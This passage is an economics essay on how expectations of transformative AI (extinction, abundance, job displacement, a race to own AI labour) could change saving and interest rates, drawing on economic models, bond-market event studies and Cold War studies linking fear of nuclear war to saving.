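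This commenter concluded that Alice probably wouldn't bother, because the best plan raises her expected utility only from 82.5 to 82.9. Those numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of where utility is zero. The better plan is worth about as much to her as spending 3 percent more in every year she is alive. She could easily lose this modest gain if she had to pay interest on a loan or give up investment returns. But if she did follow the plan, she would spend 82 percent more each year until the danger had passed.

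So the best response can be large even when ignoring it does little harm. People who are busy or not quite sure of their forecast may leave their pension contributions alone even if they accept the argument. In *On AI and Interest Rates*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns that the more drastically people change their lives for an AI future, the worse off they will be if the future turns out to be fairly normal. He isn't sure that people who expect transformative AI should spend down their wealth, since ready money could become extremely valuable while things are changing fast.

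Some people might spend the money trying to prevent the disaster. One commenter thought Alice would do this with her million dollars, and another replied that such a small sum could hardly ever affect a global risk. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who think the market is underestimating AI should consider borrowing to pay for AI safety work now. A donor who does this also saves less, though not in order to consume more.

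### If everyone wants to save less

All these examples hold the interest rate fixed while the household decides how much to save. If everyone's beliefs changed together, the rate would change too. In the economy where goods spoil and nobody can lend abroad, the interest rate had to be −60 percent to stop people from trying to save. If everyone believes there is a 10 percent chance of extinction, the rate rises to about −56 percent. If they instead believe there is a 10 percent chance that everyone's later income will be 200, the rate is about one percentage point lower than that. If they are certain that it will be 200, the rate is +100 percent. Total saving is zero in every case.

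Chow and colleagues also hold consumption fixed, so their theory does not determine how much saving would fall in an economy where investment can shrink.

How much believers cut their saving also depends on how many of them there are. The forum reply points out that one wealthy investor who expects transformative AI can consume more, but that something like tens of millions of people would have to change their saving before interest rates moved. A small group of believers could therefore cut their saving by the full amount in the examples. If belief became widespread, interest rates would rise and people would cut their saving by less than they had planned.

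Halperin noted in the Mercatus Center interview that companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which also pushes up interest rates. Higher rates encourage saving, so total saving would rise if companies' demand for capital grew by more than households' willingness to save shrank. Interest rates would be higher whether total saving rose or fell, so a rise in rates alone doesn't show that people are saving less.

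## Why expecting transformative AI could raise saving now

People who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, because their wages may stop while they still have decades to live. Even people who believe everything Musk says about growth may still save more if they doubt they will get a share of it.

### Saving against displacement

The household in the earlier examples earns 100 now, expects 40 later and saves 30. Suppose it comes to think there is a 10 percent chance that AI will be doing its work in the second period, which would leave it with no later income at all. With γ = 1 and an interest rate of zero, its saving s solves

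1/(100 − s) = 0.9/(40 + s) + 0.1/s,

and the answer is about 33.9. Its average later income has dropped from 40 to 36, and a household that was certain of 36 would save 32. So about half of the extra saving makes up for a lower average income, and the other half is precautionary.

A 10 percent chance of riches lowered saving by only 2.6. An equal chance of displacement has a larger effect because displacement would leave the household poor, and an extra unit of consumption is worth more to a poor household. With saving at 33.9, the household would consume about 74 in the ordinary future and 34 if displaced, so an extra unit would be worth more than twice as much to it if displaced. The 10 percent chance of displacement therefore gets a weight of about 20 percent in the saving decision, compared with about 3 percent for the chance of riches.

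This also means people don't have to be very sure of displacement before it affects their saving. A 50 percent chance raises saving to 43.2 and certainty raises it to 50, so a 50 percent chance produces about two thirds of the full increase. With riches, by contrast, nearly half of the change came between 90 percent and certainty.

Higher curvature strengthens the effect of displacement but weakens the effects of extinction and riches. The 10 percent chance of losing all later income raises saving to 33.3 if γ is 0.5 and to 35.3 if γ is 2.

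If the household expected displaced workers to receive benefits worth 20, half of their lost income, it would save 31.3 instead of 33.9, eliminating two thirds of the extra saving. Two people with identical forecasts about AI could therefore save quite different amounts if they disagreed about what governments would do.

Displacement risk gives young people a reason to save even if they had not planned to. The young worker in the borrowing example, who earned 100 and expected 140 later, was saving nothing. With a 10 percent chance of having no later income, this worker would save about 16, or 4 if benefits of 20 were available after displacement. People who can't borrow against future income can still build up a reserve from what they earn now.

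Expecting displacement affects saving differently from being displaced, because people who only expect it still have their old wages to save from. In Bayraktar's pessimistic scenario, the skilled share of households drops from half to about 31 percent. Households then have more reason to build up a reserve, but many of them have less income to save.

### Holding several beliefs at once

Many people who follow AI would give some probability to each of these futures. Suppose the household thinks there is a 10 percent chance of extinction, a 10 percent chance of an income of 200 and a 10 percent chance of no income, with its usual 40 in the remaining 70 percent. The equation becomes

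1/(100 − s) = 0.7/(40 + s) + 0.1/(200 + s) + 0.1/s,

and saving comes out at about 28.9. This household thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI will either end its life or completely change its finances, and it has cut its saving by about 1. If it raised the chance of displacement to just under 13 percent and left the other two alone, it would save exactly 30, as if it had never heard of AI.

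The effects nearly cancel partly because γ is set to 1. With the same three beliefs, saving falls to 23.9 if γ is 0.5 and rises to 33.1 if γ is 2. Economists use all three values, so two economists could agree about what people believe and still disagree about whether those beliefs raise or lower saving.

The effects of these beliefs on saving can also cancel out across households. If three households each held a different one of the beliefs, they would save 26.3, 27.4 and 33.9, which averages 29.2. The average would change by only 0.8, even though each household changed its saving by at least 2.6. A flat average saving rate is therefore weak evidence that people are ignoring AI.

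These effects don't cancel out for people who can't borrow. If the young worker holds the same three beliefs, and the rich future again brings five times the expected income, saving rises from zero to about 14. The worker was saving nothing to begin with, so the reasons to save less can only reduce what the fear of displacement leads the worker to save. Widespread beliefs about AI might therefore raise saving among the young while hardly changing it among people nearer retirement.

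### The race to own AI labour

A household that fears displacement has reason to save regardless of what its neighbours do. In the main version of Maresca's model, it also has to worry about how much they save.

When transformative AI arrives in this model, it takes over all human work, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. The total amount of AI labour is fixed. A household with capital k, in an economy where the average household has K, gets a share proportional to

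(k/K)^λ.

The parameter λ measures how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share, and in this version households at first spend more than their income. A household that is 10 percent richer than average when AI arrives gets 10 percent more AI labour if λ is 1, 21 percent more if λ is 2, and 46 percent more if λ is 4. Maresca mentions both markets and politics as ways richer households might secure their larger share, but doesn't specify the mechanism.

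Saving one more unit now has two benefits, and the Euler equation has a term for each:

u′(c_t) = β E[(1 + r) u′(c_t+1)] + p (λ/k) Σ β^i w_t+i u′(c_t+i).

The first term is the ordinary return on capital. In the second, p is the probability that AI arrives next year, and the sum is the value to the household of all the wages, w, that AI labour would earn from then on. Dividing by k gives the value of a slightly larger share.

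All households start with equal wealth and hold the same beliefs, so k/K stays at 1 and competing to save more changes nobody's share. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if they could agree to save less.

The extra saving isn't completely wasted, since it builds capital that raises output whether or not AI comes. It might also pay for data centres and make AI arrive sooner, but Maresca's model takes the arrival dates as given. The dilemma arises only if most people join the race to save. One believer among people who don't expect AI could get ahead by saving more, because nobody else would be trying to keep up.

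Maresca solves the model with two sets of arrival probabilities. One roughly follows the published forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and the other comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which puts more weight on the next few years. With λ = 1, households start by saving around 80 percent of output. Saving stays high for a long time with Cotra's probabilities and drops sooner with those from Metaculus. Interest rates in the first year are:

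| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Most of the increase in interest rates comes from the presence of a race for wealth. Raising λ above 1, so that wealth matters more, adds little. This is probably because a one-year rate depends on how fast consumption is growing, and a more intense race lowers consumption both this year and next, so its growth changes little.

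### Where the 80 percent comes from

Before anyone expects transformative AI, households in Maresca's model save about 29 percent of output and consume 71 percent. If they raise their saving to 80 percent within a year, their consumption falls by more than 70 percent. Maresca calls the saving rates "admittedly extreme".

The prize is large relative to what households own now. With logarithmic utility, each year's term in the sum is β^i multiplied by the ratio of wages to consumption. That ratio is close to 1 after AI arrives, however fast the economy grows, because wages and consumption grow together. Since β is 0.99, the terms shrink slowly and add up to about 97. Before AI arrives, a household owns capital worth about 9.6 years of its consumption. With λ = 1, a 1 percent chance that AI arrives next year therefore raises the value of an extra unit of saving by roughly 0.01 × 97/9.6, or 10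 percent, as if the annual return on capital had risen from 3 to 13 percent.

Much of the reward for competing for a larger share of the economy comes from households' patience. If β were 0.96, the sum would be about 22 instead of 97, and the reward would be less than a quarter as large. The growth rate after arrival hardly matters, because under logarithmic utility a given share is worth about as much in a slow-growing economy as in a fast-growing one.

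The total amount of AI labour is also fixed. As households get wealthier, each extra unit of capital buys a smaller fraction of it, which eventually weakens the incentive to save more than other households. But it takes years to build that much capital. Until then, households can satisfy the Euler equation only by consuming so little that another unit of consumption today is worth as much as another unit of saving.

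The model has no frictions to slow households' saving. They all accept the same forecast at the same moment, no rent or mortgage stops them from cutting their consumption by 70 percent, and they can turn any amount of output into new capital at no extra cost. Maresca suggests adding differing beliefs, borrowing constraints and gradual automation, and expects that households would still race to save, but less intensely.

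Unequal wealth would complicate the race more than slow it. If λ is 2, a dollar saved by a household with a tenth of average wealth buys only a tenth as much AI labour as one saved by a household with average wealth. Poorer households might reasonably decide they had no chance and stop competing, while the rich competed harder.

The weakest assumption in Maresca's model is probably that all kinds of capital bring a share of future AI labour. Each household receives AI labour in proportion to its total wealth, so a warehouse counts as much as AI company shares of equal value. In a stock market, people who want a claim on future AI profits have to buy it from someone who also knows what it might be worth. The price would already include the expected profits, leaving no extra reward for saving more. Maresca's result needs wealth to bring some advantage that people can't trade in advance, such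 as political influence or access to private deals.

The high interest rates also depend on the assumption that only capital, not bonds, counts towards a household's share of AI labour. A household that lends money gives up the chance of a larger share and wants compensation, so the interest rate on bonds rises far above the return on capital. (Nobody lends in the model, because the households are identical. The table shows the rates at which none would want to lend.) If bonds counted too, households would still save 80 percent, but lenders would need no compensation, and the interest rate would fall along with the return on capital as households accumulated more capital.

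### What worried households can buy

Maresca has since written a second paper, in which transformative AI lowers interest rates. According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent.

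The new model has different kinds of households. In a passage quoted in Blockworks' financial newsletter *AI could send interest rates higher*, people who live on their wages and can't invest in risky assets save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". Because they can hold only safe assets, they lend at almost any rate. Maresca regards the two papers as opposite ends of the range of theoretical possibilities.

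In both papers, some households save more because AI threatens their wages. In the first, everyone can buy the capital that gains from AI, and nobody wants to lend, whereas many workers in the second can save only by lending. The near-zero interest rate seems to arise once the economy is already growing fast, so it isn't an effect of anticipation. Investors do set bond yields in advance, and the abstract reports a muted fall in yields at every maturity.

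*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) is also about the difficulty of buying protection. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote a specification of about a page and a half, and AI agents produced the model and nearly all of the text. The "singularity" in the model is a sudden jump in AI productivity that takes income away from the typical investing household. Total consumption rises by 50 percent, but the household's share halves, so it consumes 25 percent less.

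Shares in listed AI companies offer some protection because their dividends more than triple when the singularity comes. With γ = 4, an extra unit of consumption is also worth about three times as much to the household at that point, so investors will pay a lot for these shares. If the annual chance of a singularity is 1 percent and there is no risk of extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their annual dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. At a 0.1 percent chance, the multiples are 10.4 and 9.8.

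The protection is incomplete because founders and early investors hold much of the AI wealth privately, and some of the companies that would displace workers may not exist yet. If households could buy a stake in all AI wealth, including those future companies, they could insure themselves, and most of the gap between the two prices would close.

Chen's model takes people's consumption as given, so we can't use it to work out how much they would save, only how much they would like to. If we add a safe bond to the model and keep the same parameters, the household's Euler equation gives an interest rate of about 12.8 percent with no chance of a singularity and 10.4 percent with a 1 percent chance each year. Both rates are unrealistically high, but the drop of more than two points shows how much more attractive saving becomes.

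Whether better insurance would reduce saving depends on the curvature of utility, γ. Suppose the two-period household can buy an asset that returns five units if it is displaced and one unit otherwise. With γ = 2, its saving falls from 35.3 to 30.1, because a small holding is now enough to live on. With γ = 1, its saving stays at 33.9, because the higher return makes each unit saved more useful but also reduces the need to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. In practice such an asset would be expensive, like the AI shares in Chen's model, and the household would gain less from it.

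Government transfers could replace the missing insurance. In a more extreme version of Chen's model, output rises tenfold and the household's share falls to a twentieth of its original level, so its consumption halves. A 30 percent tax on the AI owners would leave the household with 3.5 times its original consumption, even if more than a quarter of the revenue were wasted. A household that trusted its government to do this would have no reason to fear displacement, and would save like one that expected to become rich.

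In the preface, the part written by a human, Chen acknowledges some errors. One formal result, about when households would want to block AI development, is wrong as stated unless extinction is ruled out. The share prices above don't depend on that result.

### More things to buy

Even households that expect to be rich might save more if AI leads to better goods worth saving for, as Decker argued. For improvements to existing goods, this argument holds only if γ is below 1. The argument is stronger for entirely new goods.

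In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a medieval society with one consumption good, horses. Its economists could measure how quickly people lose interest in extra horses, but they would learn little from this about how much a rich person would value more money once it could also buy books, medicine and air travel.

A small change to the usual formula captures the idea. Suppose a household divides its spending, C, equally among N products, and what it gets from each depends only on how much of that product it has. An extra unit of spending is then worth

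(C/N)^(−γ).

If consumption (C) and the number of products (N) grow by the same proportion, a household values an extra dollar as much as before. This would be true even if the household became five times richer, as long as the number of products also grew fivefold.

With γ = 1, a 10 percent chance of a later income of 200 lowered saving from 30 to 27.4. If that future also has five times as many products, saving rises from 30 to 31.9. Saving stays at 30, whatever the value of γ, if the rich future has about 3.3 times as many products as the ordinary one, because spending per product is then the same in both.

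Trammell reaches a similar conclusion about the present economy in a formal paper. Economists have found it hard to explain why people save so much if extra consumption soon loses its value. According to the paper's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), high saving is compatible with this loss of value if people expect new products to make later consumption more valuable.

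The formula makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it treats every new product as an addition. Many new products replace old ones, as streaming replaced video rental, and then N doesn't change. The argument also requires that the new products cost money. If AI made a longer life free for everyone, people wouldn't need to save for the treatment, though they might want savings to live on for the extra years. Finally, savers would have to expect the new products now. It is hard to save for something nobody has thought of yet, although a general belief that there will be wonderful things to buy might be enough.

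### Optimism among companies and their owners

In the mechanisms above, saving rises because households want to hold more wealth. It can also rise because companies want more capital and offer better returns to get it. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, optimism about AI raises share prices and makes companies want to invest more. Interest rates rise, and the owners of capital postpone some consumption to pay for the new equipment.

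This optimism can have permanent effects on saving even if it was excessive. AI investment moves income towards capital owners, who save a larger share as they get richer. If the optimism lasts until the capital stock passes a certain threshold, their saving can sustain the larger capital stock even after share prices fall back. If the optimism ends sooner, the economy returns to where it was.

The table below shows which way each expectation pushes saving and the safe interest rate. Chow and colleagues analyse the cases in the first two rows. In most rows, saving and the interest rate move in opposite directions, because a household that is keener to save will accept a lower return. The exceptions are the race for AI labour and companies' demand for capital. In both, people want to own capital so much that borrowers have to offer lenders a higher return.

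| What people expect | Saving now | Safe interest rate | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Falls | Rises | Weaker if curvature is high |
| Riches for everyone | Falls | Rises | Weaker or reversed if savings would also earn much more |
| Displacement | Rises | Falls | Weaker if displaced workers would get benefits |
| Displacement, with no way to buy private AI companies | Rises | Falls | Lack of insurance adds to saving only if γ is above 1 |
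| A race for AI labour | Rises | Rises | The interest rate falls if bonds also count as wealth |
| Riches and many new products | Rises | Falls | Products must multiply faster than spending |
| High profits from investing in AI | Rises | Rises | Owners must be willing to postpone consumption |

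## What interest rates and asset prices can show

Economists first looked for the anticipation effect in bond markets. If AI made many people want to save less, long-term interest rates should rise. Bond prices are public and change daily. The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) argues for consulting them because the people whose trades set those prices lose money when they are wrong.

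The relevant rate is the real interest rate, what a lender earns above inflation. Several governments sell bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, and the yields on these bonds measure the real rate fairly directly. Chow and colleagues use rates on loans of ten years or longer. Over shorter periods, a central bank slows the economy when it raises rates, so high rates can coincide with low growth.

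Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless and abundance might make them valuable, so two beliefs that both lower saving could move share prices in opposite directions. The companies that profit from AI may also be private ones. Even growth that everyone shares can lower share prices. If dividends grow at rate g for ever, a share costs 1/(r − g) times its annual dividend. With the Ramsey rule, that becomes

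1 / (ρ + (γ − 1)g).

With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 2, raising growth from 2 to 5 percent cuts the price from 33 times the dividend to 17. With γ at 1, the price is 100 times the dividend at any growth rate.

### Interest rates and expected growth

Chow and colleagues tested whether interest rates rise with expected growth, using ten-year forecasts that the survey firm Consensus Economics collected from professional forecasters. The forecasts cover 89 countries over about 30 years. The researchers compared them with ten-year real interest rates, after subtracting an estimate of each government's default risk from the rates.

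In countries with inflation-linked bonds, which supply about 400 observations, an extra percentage point of expected growth goes with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. The figure is only 0.2 in the larger sample, where the researchers calculated real rates by subtracting forecast inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. They trust comparisons of changes more, whether from one survey to the next or over two or five years. Those estimates range from about 0.2 to 1 and average 0.53.

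In the Ramsey rule, this number is γ. If 0.53 also applied to extreme growth, a rise in growth from 2 to 30 percent would add about 15 percentage points to the real interest rate. This is an extrapolation, because no forecaster in the sample expected growth anywhere near 30 percent, but even a quarter of that increase would be easy to see.

Expected growth explains only 1 to 27 percent of the variation in real rates, depending on the regression. The estimates are also correlations. The November 2023 draft describes a causal test based on announcements of new patents, but that test was still in progress.

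There is less evidence on mortality. *AGI and the EMH* found essentially no studies linking real interest rates to extinction risk, so it relies on studies of how individuals save or invest when their life expectancy changes, and on Cold War data about nuclear fears. Ordinary disasters are a poor guide to how extinction risk affects interest rates. They leave survivors, who would be glad to own safe bonds, so fear of an ordinary disaster can lower rates.

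### Today's yields

The US 30-year real interest rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. *AGI and the EMH* concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 to 50 years or they were badly wrong.

Real rates have risen considerably since then. In the Mercatus Center interview, recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 or 25 years. By August it was above 3 percent, according to the Chinese market report *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (金融界, 2026). The asset manager State Street put the ten-year rate at about 1.9 percent in April, and *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) reported 2.95 percent in early December.

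In the model from *AGI and the EMH*, the prospect of safe AI raised the 30-year rate from 2.8 to 5.8 percent. A rate of 3 percent is close to the model's rate without that prospect. But the model's no-AI rate was already 1.2 points above the actual rate at the end of 2022, so the change since then may be a better guide than the level. The 30-year rate has risen by at least 1.4 points, nearly half of the increase in the model.

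The essay also fitted a line through past real rates and the growth that followed them in four rich countries. At the end of 2022, the line predicted American growth of 2.6 percent a year for the next decade. Extended to a ten-year rate of 2.95 percent, it predicts about 4 percent, which is still far below 30 percent. The essay warned readers not to take such predictions seriously. In March, Halperin judged that interest rates were strong evidence against growth of 30 percent any time soon, but that a rise in growth to 5 percent would be hard to detect in them.

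AI is only one of several explanations for the rise in bond yields. Kirchner (2026), in *What's not to like about rising bond yields?*, mentions a supply shock from the Gulf, expectations of tighter monetary policy and worries about government debt, and calls the rise "narratively over-determined". Yields rose in Britain and Germany too. One fund manager quoted by 金融界 thought defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more in Europe than AI spending.

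### Yields around the release of new models

An event study avoids some of this trouble by using only data from the weeks around a piece of news. In the 2025 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi examined major AI releases from 2023 and 2024. Their July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They track US government bond yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 after it, and also try a window of 15 days each way.

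Yields fell on both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the model's release. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers often get models early.

To see whether this could be luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that chance alone would produce a movement this large about 4 percent of the time in the shorter window and 13 percent in the longer one.

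The fall in yields is concentrated around 17 of the 30 release dates, when forecasters on Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI closer. For these dates, the corresponding odds of a chance result are 0.7 and 4 percent. Around the other 13 dates, yields did not change reliably in either direction. Bigger moves in the forecast also went with bigger moves in yields in the shorter window, but not in the longer one.

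Thirty events is a small sample, so unrelated news near a few of the dates could affect the result. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before the release of GPT-4 and the first Claude model, and bank failures also move bond yields. Leaving out any single date makes little difference, but leaving out certain sets of two or three makes the result statistically insignificant.

### Why would yields fall?

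Chow and colleagues' theory predicts that interest rates will rise, not fall, if new models make transformative AI seem closer. In the simplest version of that theory, with one representative household and γ = 2, the observed fall implies that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to about 1.5 and 2.9 points, which Andrews and Farboodi find surprisingly large.

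Some evidence suggests that the second possibility, a change in the odds of extinction or abundance, is not the full explanation. Either outcome would make an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond equally useless to their owners, so a change in the odds should not affect the ratio of the two prices. For long-term bonds, the ratio did change.

Faster AI progress probably didn't make people expect less growth, but it may have made some of them expect a smaller share of it and put more savings into safe bonds, like the wage earners in Maresca's second model. OMFIF's *MIT economists surprised by bond market reaction to AI* (2026) similarly argues that people who lose out from AI will weaken growth too much for bond prices to reflect a broad expansion. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that uncertainty about total consumption played very little part. But their calculation includes only one household,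 so it can't rule out that individual workers became more afraid of losing their jobs.

Yields will also fall, even if nobody expects to be poorer, if rich households get most of the gains from AI and save a large share of them, because those households will want more safe assets. Companies could also push yields down by waiting to learn more about the technology before making investments they can't reverse.

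The fall may reflect expectations of better public finances rather than any change in saving. Faster growth would bring in more tax, which would make American government debt safer and let the government borrow more cheaply. The bond manager PIMCO says in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that both precautionary saving and better public finances could lower rates. Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against an American default, which is some evidence against the public-finance explanation.

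*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) poses the biggest challenge to the result. It added more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, bringing the total to 47 releases, 23 of them open. Over the 15-day window, long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about 0.1 points around open ones. Across all 47, the change was roughly zero.

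Open and closed models use similar technology, and Metaculus forecasts moved in similar ways around releases of both. If investors were reacting only to the approach of transformative AI, whether a model is open shouldn't matter so much. Perhaps they expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or to lead more companies to borrow to buy their own computers. The difference could also be a coincidence of timing. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the forecast date closer and releases that pushed it back, though this distinction matters most in Andrews and Farboodi's revision. They report similar results after adding Meta and DeepSeek, which both release open models, so the disagreement is partly about which open models to count.

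The event study is also hard to reconcile with the level of yields. Thirty falls of 0.1 percentage points would add up to 3 points, or somewhat less because the windows overlap. Yet the ten-year real rate rose from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 to 1.9 percent in April 2026. Either the falls wore off after six weeks, or something else pushed yields up by a similar amount.

### From interest rates back to saving

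A rise of one point in the real interest rate can go with more saving or with less. Take an economy in which households want to save 10 + 2r percent of output and companies want to invest 22 − 2r percent, where r is the interest rate in percent. The two are equal at a rate of 3 percent, with saving at 16 percent. Three different changes would each raise the rate to 4 percent:

| Change, at any given interest rate | Interest rate | Saving |
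|---|---|---|
| Companies want to invest 4 points more | 4% | 18% |
| Households want to save 4 points less | 4% | 14% |
| Companies want to invest 2 points more and households to save 2 points less | 4% | 16% |

Companies want to invest more now. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, according to 金融界, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the rise in real yields to this borrowing and to that of governments. If that is right, expectations about AI could be raising both interest rates and saving.

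Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, attributes the long decline in advanced economies' real interest rates to large shifts in both the supply of capital and the demand for it, with supply the more important. Reaching that conclusion required a model of the whole capital market, because the interest rate alone was not enough to separate the two.

Rich people also have more influence on prices. Suppose one investor with $50 million expects abundance and wants to save less, while 1,000 workers with $20,000 each ($20 million in total) fear for their jobs and want to save more. If influence on prices is proportional to wealth, and each person wants to change their saving by the same fraction of their wealth, the interest rate rises even though 1,000 of the 1,001 people want to save more.

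Chow and colleagues point out that investors who anticipate AI can move interest rates even if consumers never look ahead. If rates rise, households might save more because their bank offers a better return. A researcher who saw only the higher rate might wrongly conclude that households expected to be rich.

In Maresca's model of a race for AI labour, high interest rates accompany high saving, and in Maresca's second model, low rates accompany a boom. An economist therefore can't safely infer low saving from high rates or slow growth from low rates.

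## Fear of nuclear war and saving

Interest rates don't measure how much people save, but economists have also studied saving directly during the Cold War, when many people expected a catastrophe. In a 1963 Gallup poll, 89 percent of Americans put their chances of surviving a nuclear war at 50-50 or worse. In a late 1981 Associated Press/NBC News poll, 76 percent said war was likely within a few years. If fear of extinction makes people save less, Americans should have saved least when the Cold War looked most dangerous.

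Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, was the first to test whether fear of nuclear war affects saving. Slemrod starts from the extinction argument, that people have less reason to save if a war may kill them and their heirs. Slemrod adds that the war would also destroy factories and other capital, so companies should want to invest less, especially in projects that take decades to pay off.

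Both changes reduce total saving. In the simple economy of the last section, if fear of war lowers both what households want to save and what companies want to invest by two percentage points, saving falls from 16 to 14 percent and the interest rate stays at 3 percent. Because the rate does not change, a study of interest rates would not detect the fall in saving.

### The Doomsday Clock and American saving

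To test the idea, Slemrod needed a yearly measure of how likely people thought nuclear war was. Pollsters had often asked about this, but never with the same question over the whole period. Since 1947, however, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had printed a clock that its editors set closer to midnight the greater they thought the danger was. The clock started at seven minutes to midnight. The editors moved it to two minutes in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had developed the hydrogen bomb, and it stood at twelve minutes in the mid-1960s and again in the early 1970s.

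Slemrod measured net private saving as a share of the sum of after-tax income and retained corporate profits. He regressed this rate on the Doomsday Clock setting, income, wealth and unemployment, using annual data from 1948 to 1979. Moving the clock from twelve minutes to midnight to two is associated with a 1.7 percentage point fall in the saving rate. This is a large effect, since the rate averaged 10.2 percent over the period with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Nearly all of it comes from the previous year's clock setting. Using a five-year average of the clock instead gives a fall of 1.9 points.

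The clock explains saving in the 1970s poorly, because it showed less danger than in the 1950s but Americans saved no more. Slemrod explains this by arguing that a war would have killed more people in the 1970s, when both sides had many more weapons. In two further regressions, he therefore subtracts the clock setting from 17, an arbitrary value for "no threat", and multiplies the result by the number of Soviet missiles and bombers.

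These regressions fit the data better, but they imply much larger effects. With the Soviet arsenal at its 1979 size, moving the clock from nine minutes to four would lower saving by 3.9 points, compared with about 0.8 in the regression that uses the clock alone. Part of the problem may be that the Soviet arsenal grew through most of the period, so its estimated effect could include the effects of anything else that changed steadily over those decades.

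In all four regressions, one of the war variables is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. But the significance test treats each of the 32 years as new evidence, even though the clock changed only eight times. Saving was low in the 1950s, high in the mid-1960s and lower again later, and the clock followed roughly the same path. Anything else that peaked in the mid-1960s could produce a similar correlation.

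The errors in the regressions are also correlated from one year to the next. The Durbin-Watson statistic, a standard test for this, is 2 when there is no correlation and about 1.18 in the two regressions without weapons. Roughly 40 percent of one year's unexplained saving therefore carried over into the next, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Slemrod corrected for this and got similar estimates, though one was no longer significant at the 5 percent level. That estimate, but not the other three, also lost significance when Slemrod added the age of the population, taxes on capital and defence spending.

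The clock also records the opinion of a magazine's editors. It stood at seven minutes throughout 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, although *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* found that ordinary people's fears rose during crises and fell when things were calm. Slemrod argues that a more sensitive measure would probably show a larger effect, because random errors in a variable usually make its effect look smaller. That is true, but the editors' errors may not have been random. The editors preferred a few large moves to many small ones, and their judgement of the state of the world may have been related to other things that affected saving.

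The published version, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986), added an index of press coverage of nuclear war, with the same result. Slemrod still did not regard the tests as conclusive.

### How frightened would people have to be?

Slemrod also asked whether a fall of 1.7 points was a believable response. The calculation uses a household that lives for two periods of about thirty years. It receives 80 percent of its lifetime resources, W, in the first period. Savings double in value by the second, and the household multiplies the value of later consumption by 0.75. If p is the probability that a nuclear war kills everyone between the two periods, the household consumes

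c₁ = 2W / (2 + [1.5(1 − p)]^(1/γ))

in the first. The 1.5 is the return of 2 multiplied by the 0.75. A higher p makes the denominator smaller, so consumption rises and saving falls.

The table shows how many percentage points the household's saving rate falls when p rises from near zero. Slemrod's published figures come first, followed in brackets by figures recalculated from the equation. The recalculated figures are about a quarter smaller for γ = 2 and γ = 5.

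| γ | p rises by 5 points | p rises by 10 points | p rises by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 (1.5) | 3.1 (3.1) | 6.2 (6.1) |
| 2 | 1.0 (0.7) | 2.0 (1.5) | 3.9 (2.9) |
| 5 | 0.4 (0.3) | 0.8 (0.6) | 1.5 (1.1) |

(The paper prints the middle entry for γ = 5 as 0.076, or 7.6 points. It should be 0.0076, half of the entry for 20 points.)

The estimate of 1.7 points is near the middle of the table with either set of figures. For saving to be 1.7 points lower at two minutes to midnight than at twelve, the perceived thirty-year probability of war would have to be higher by about 5 points if γ is 1, 11 points if γ is 2 and 26 points if γ is 5. The first two increases seem quite possible. The estimates that include Soviet weapons are harder to believe. A fall of 3.9 points in saving, from a clock move half as large, would require the probability to rise by about 12 points if γ is 1 and 24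 if γ is 2.

Slemrod cited polls from the 1950s and 1960s as evidence that people were this frightened. Between 40 and 65 percent of people with an opinion expected a world war within five years, and 60 to 75 percent thought that in such a war the enemy would use hydrogen bombs against the United States. Slemrod concluded that a quarter to a half of Americans probably thought a nuclear war was likely within five years.

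These polls show that many people took the danger seriously, but the calculation depends on how much their fear changed between the most and least dangerous years. If someone put the chance of nuclear war at 30 percent in both 1955 and 1965, fear of war can't explain why that person saved more in 1965.

### Correcting the saving figures

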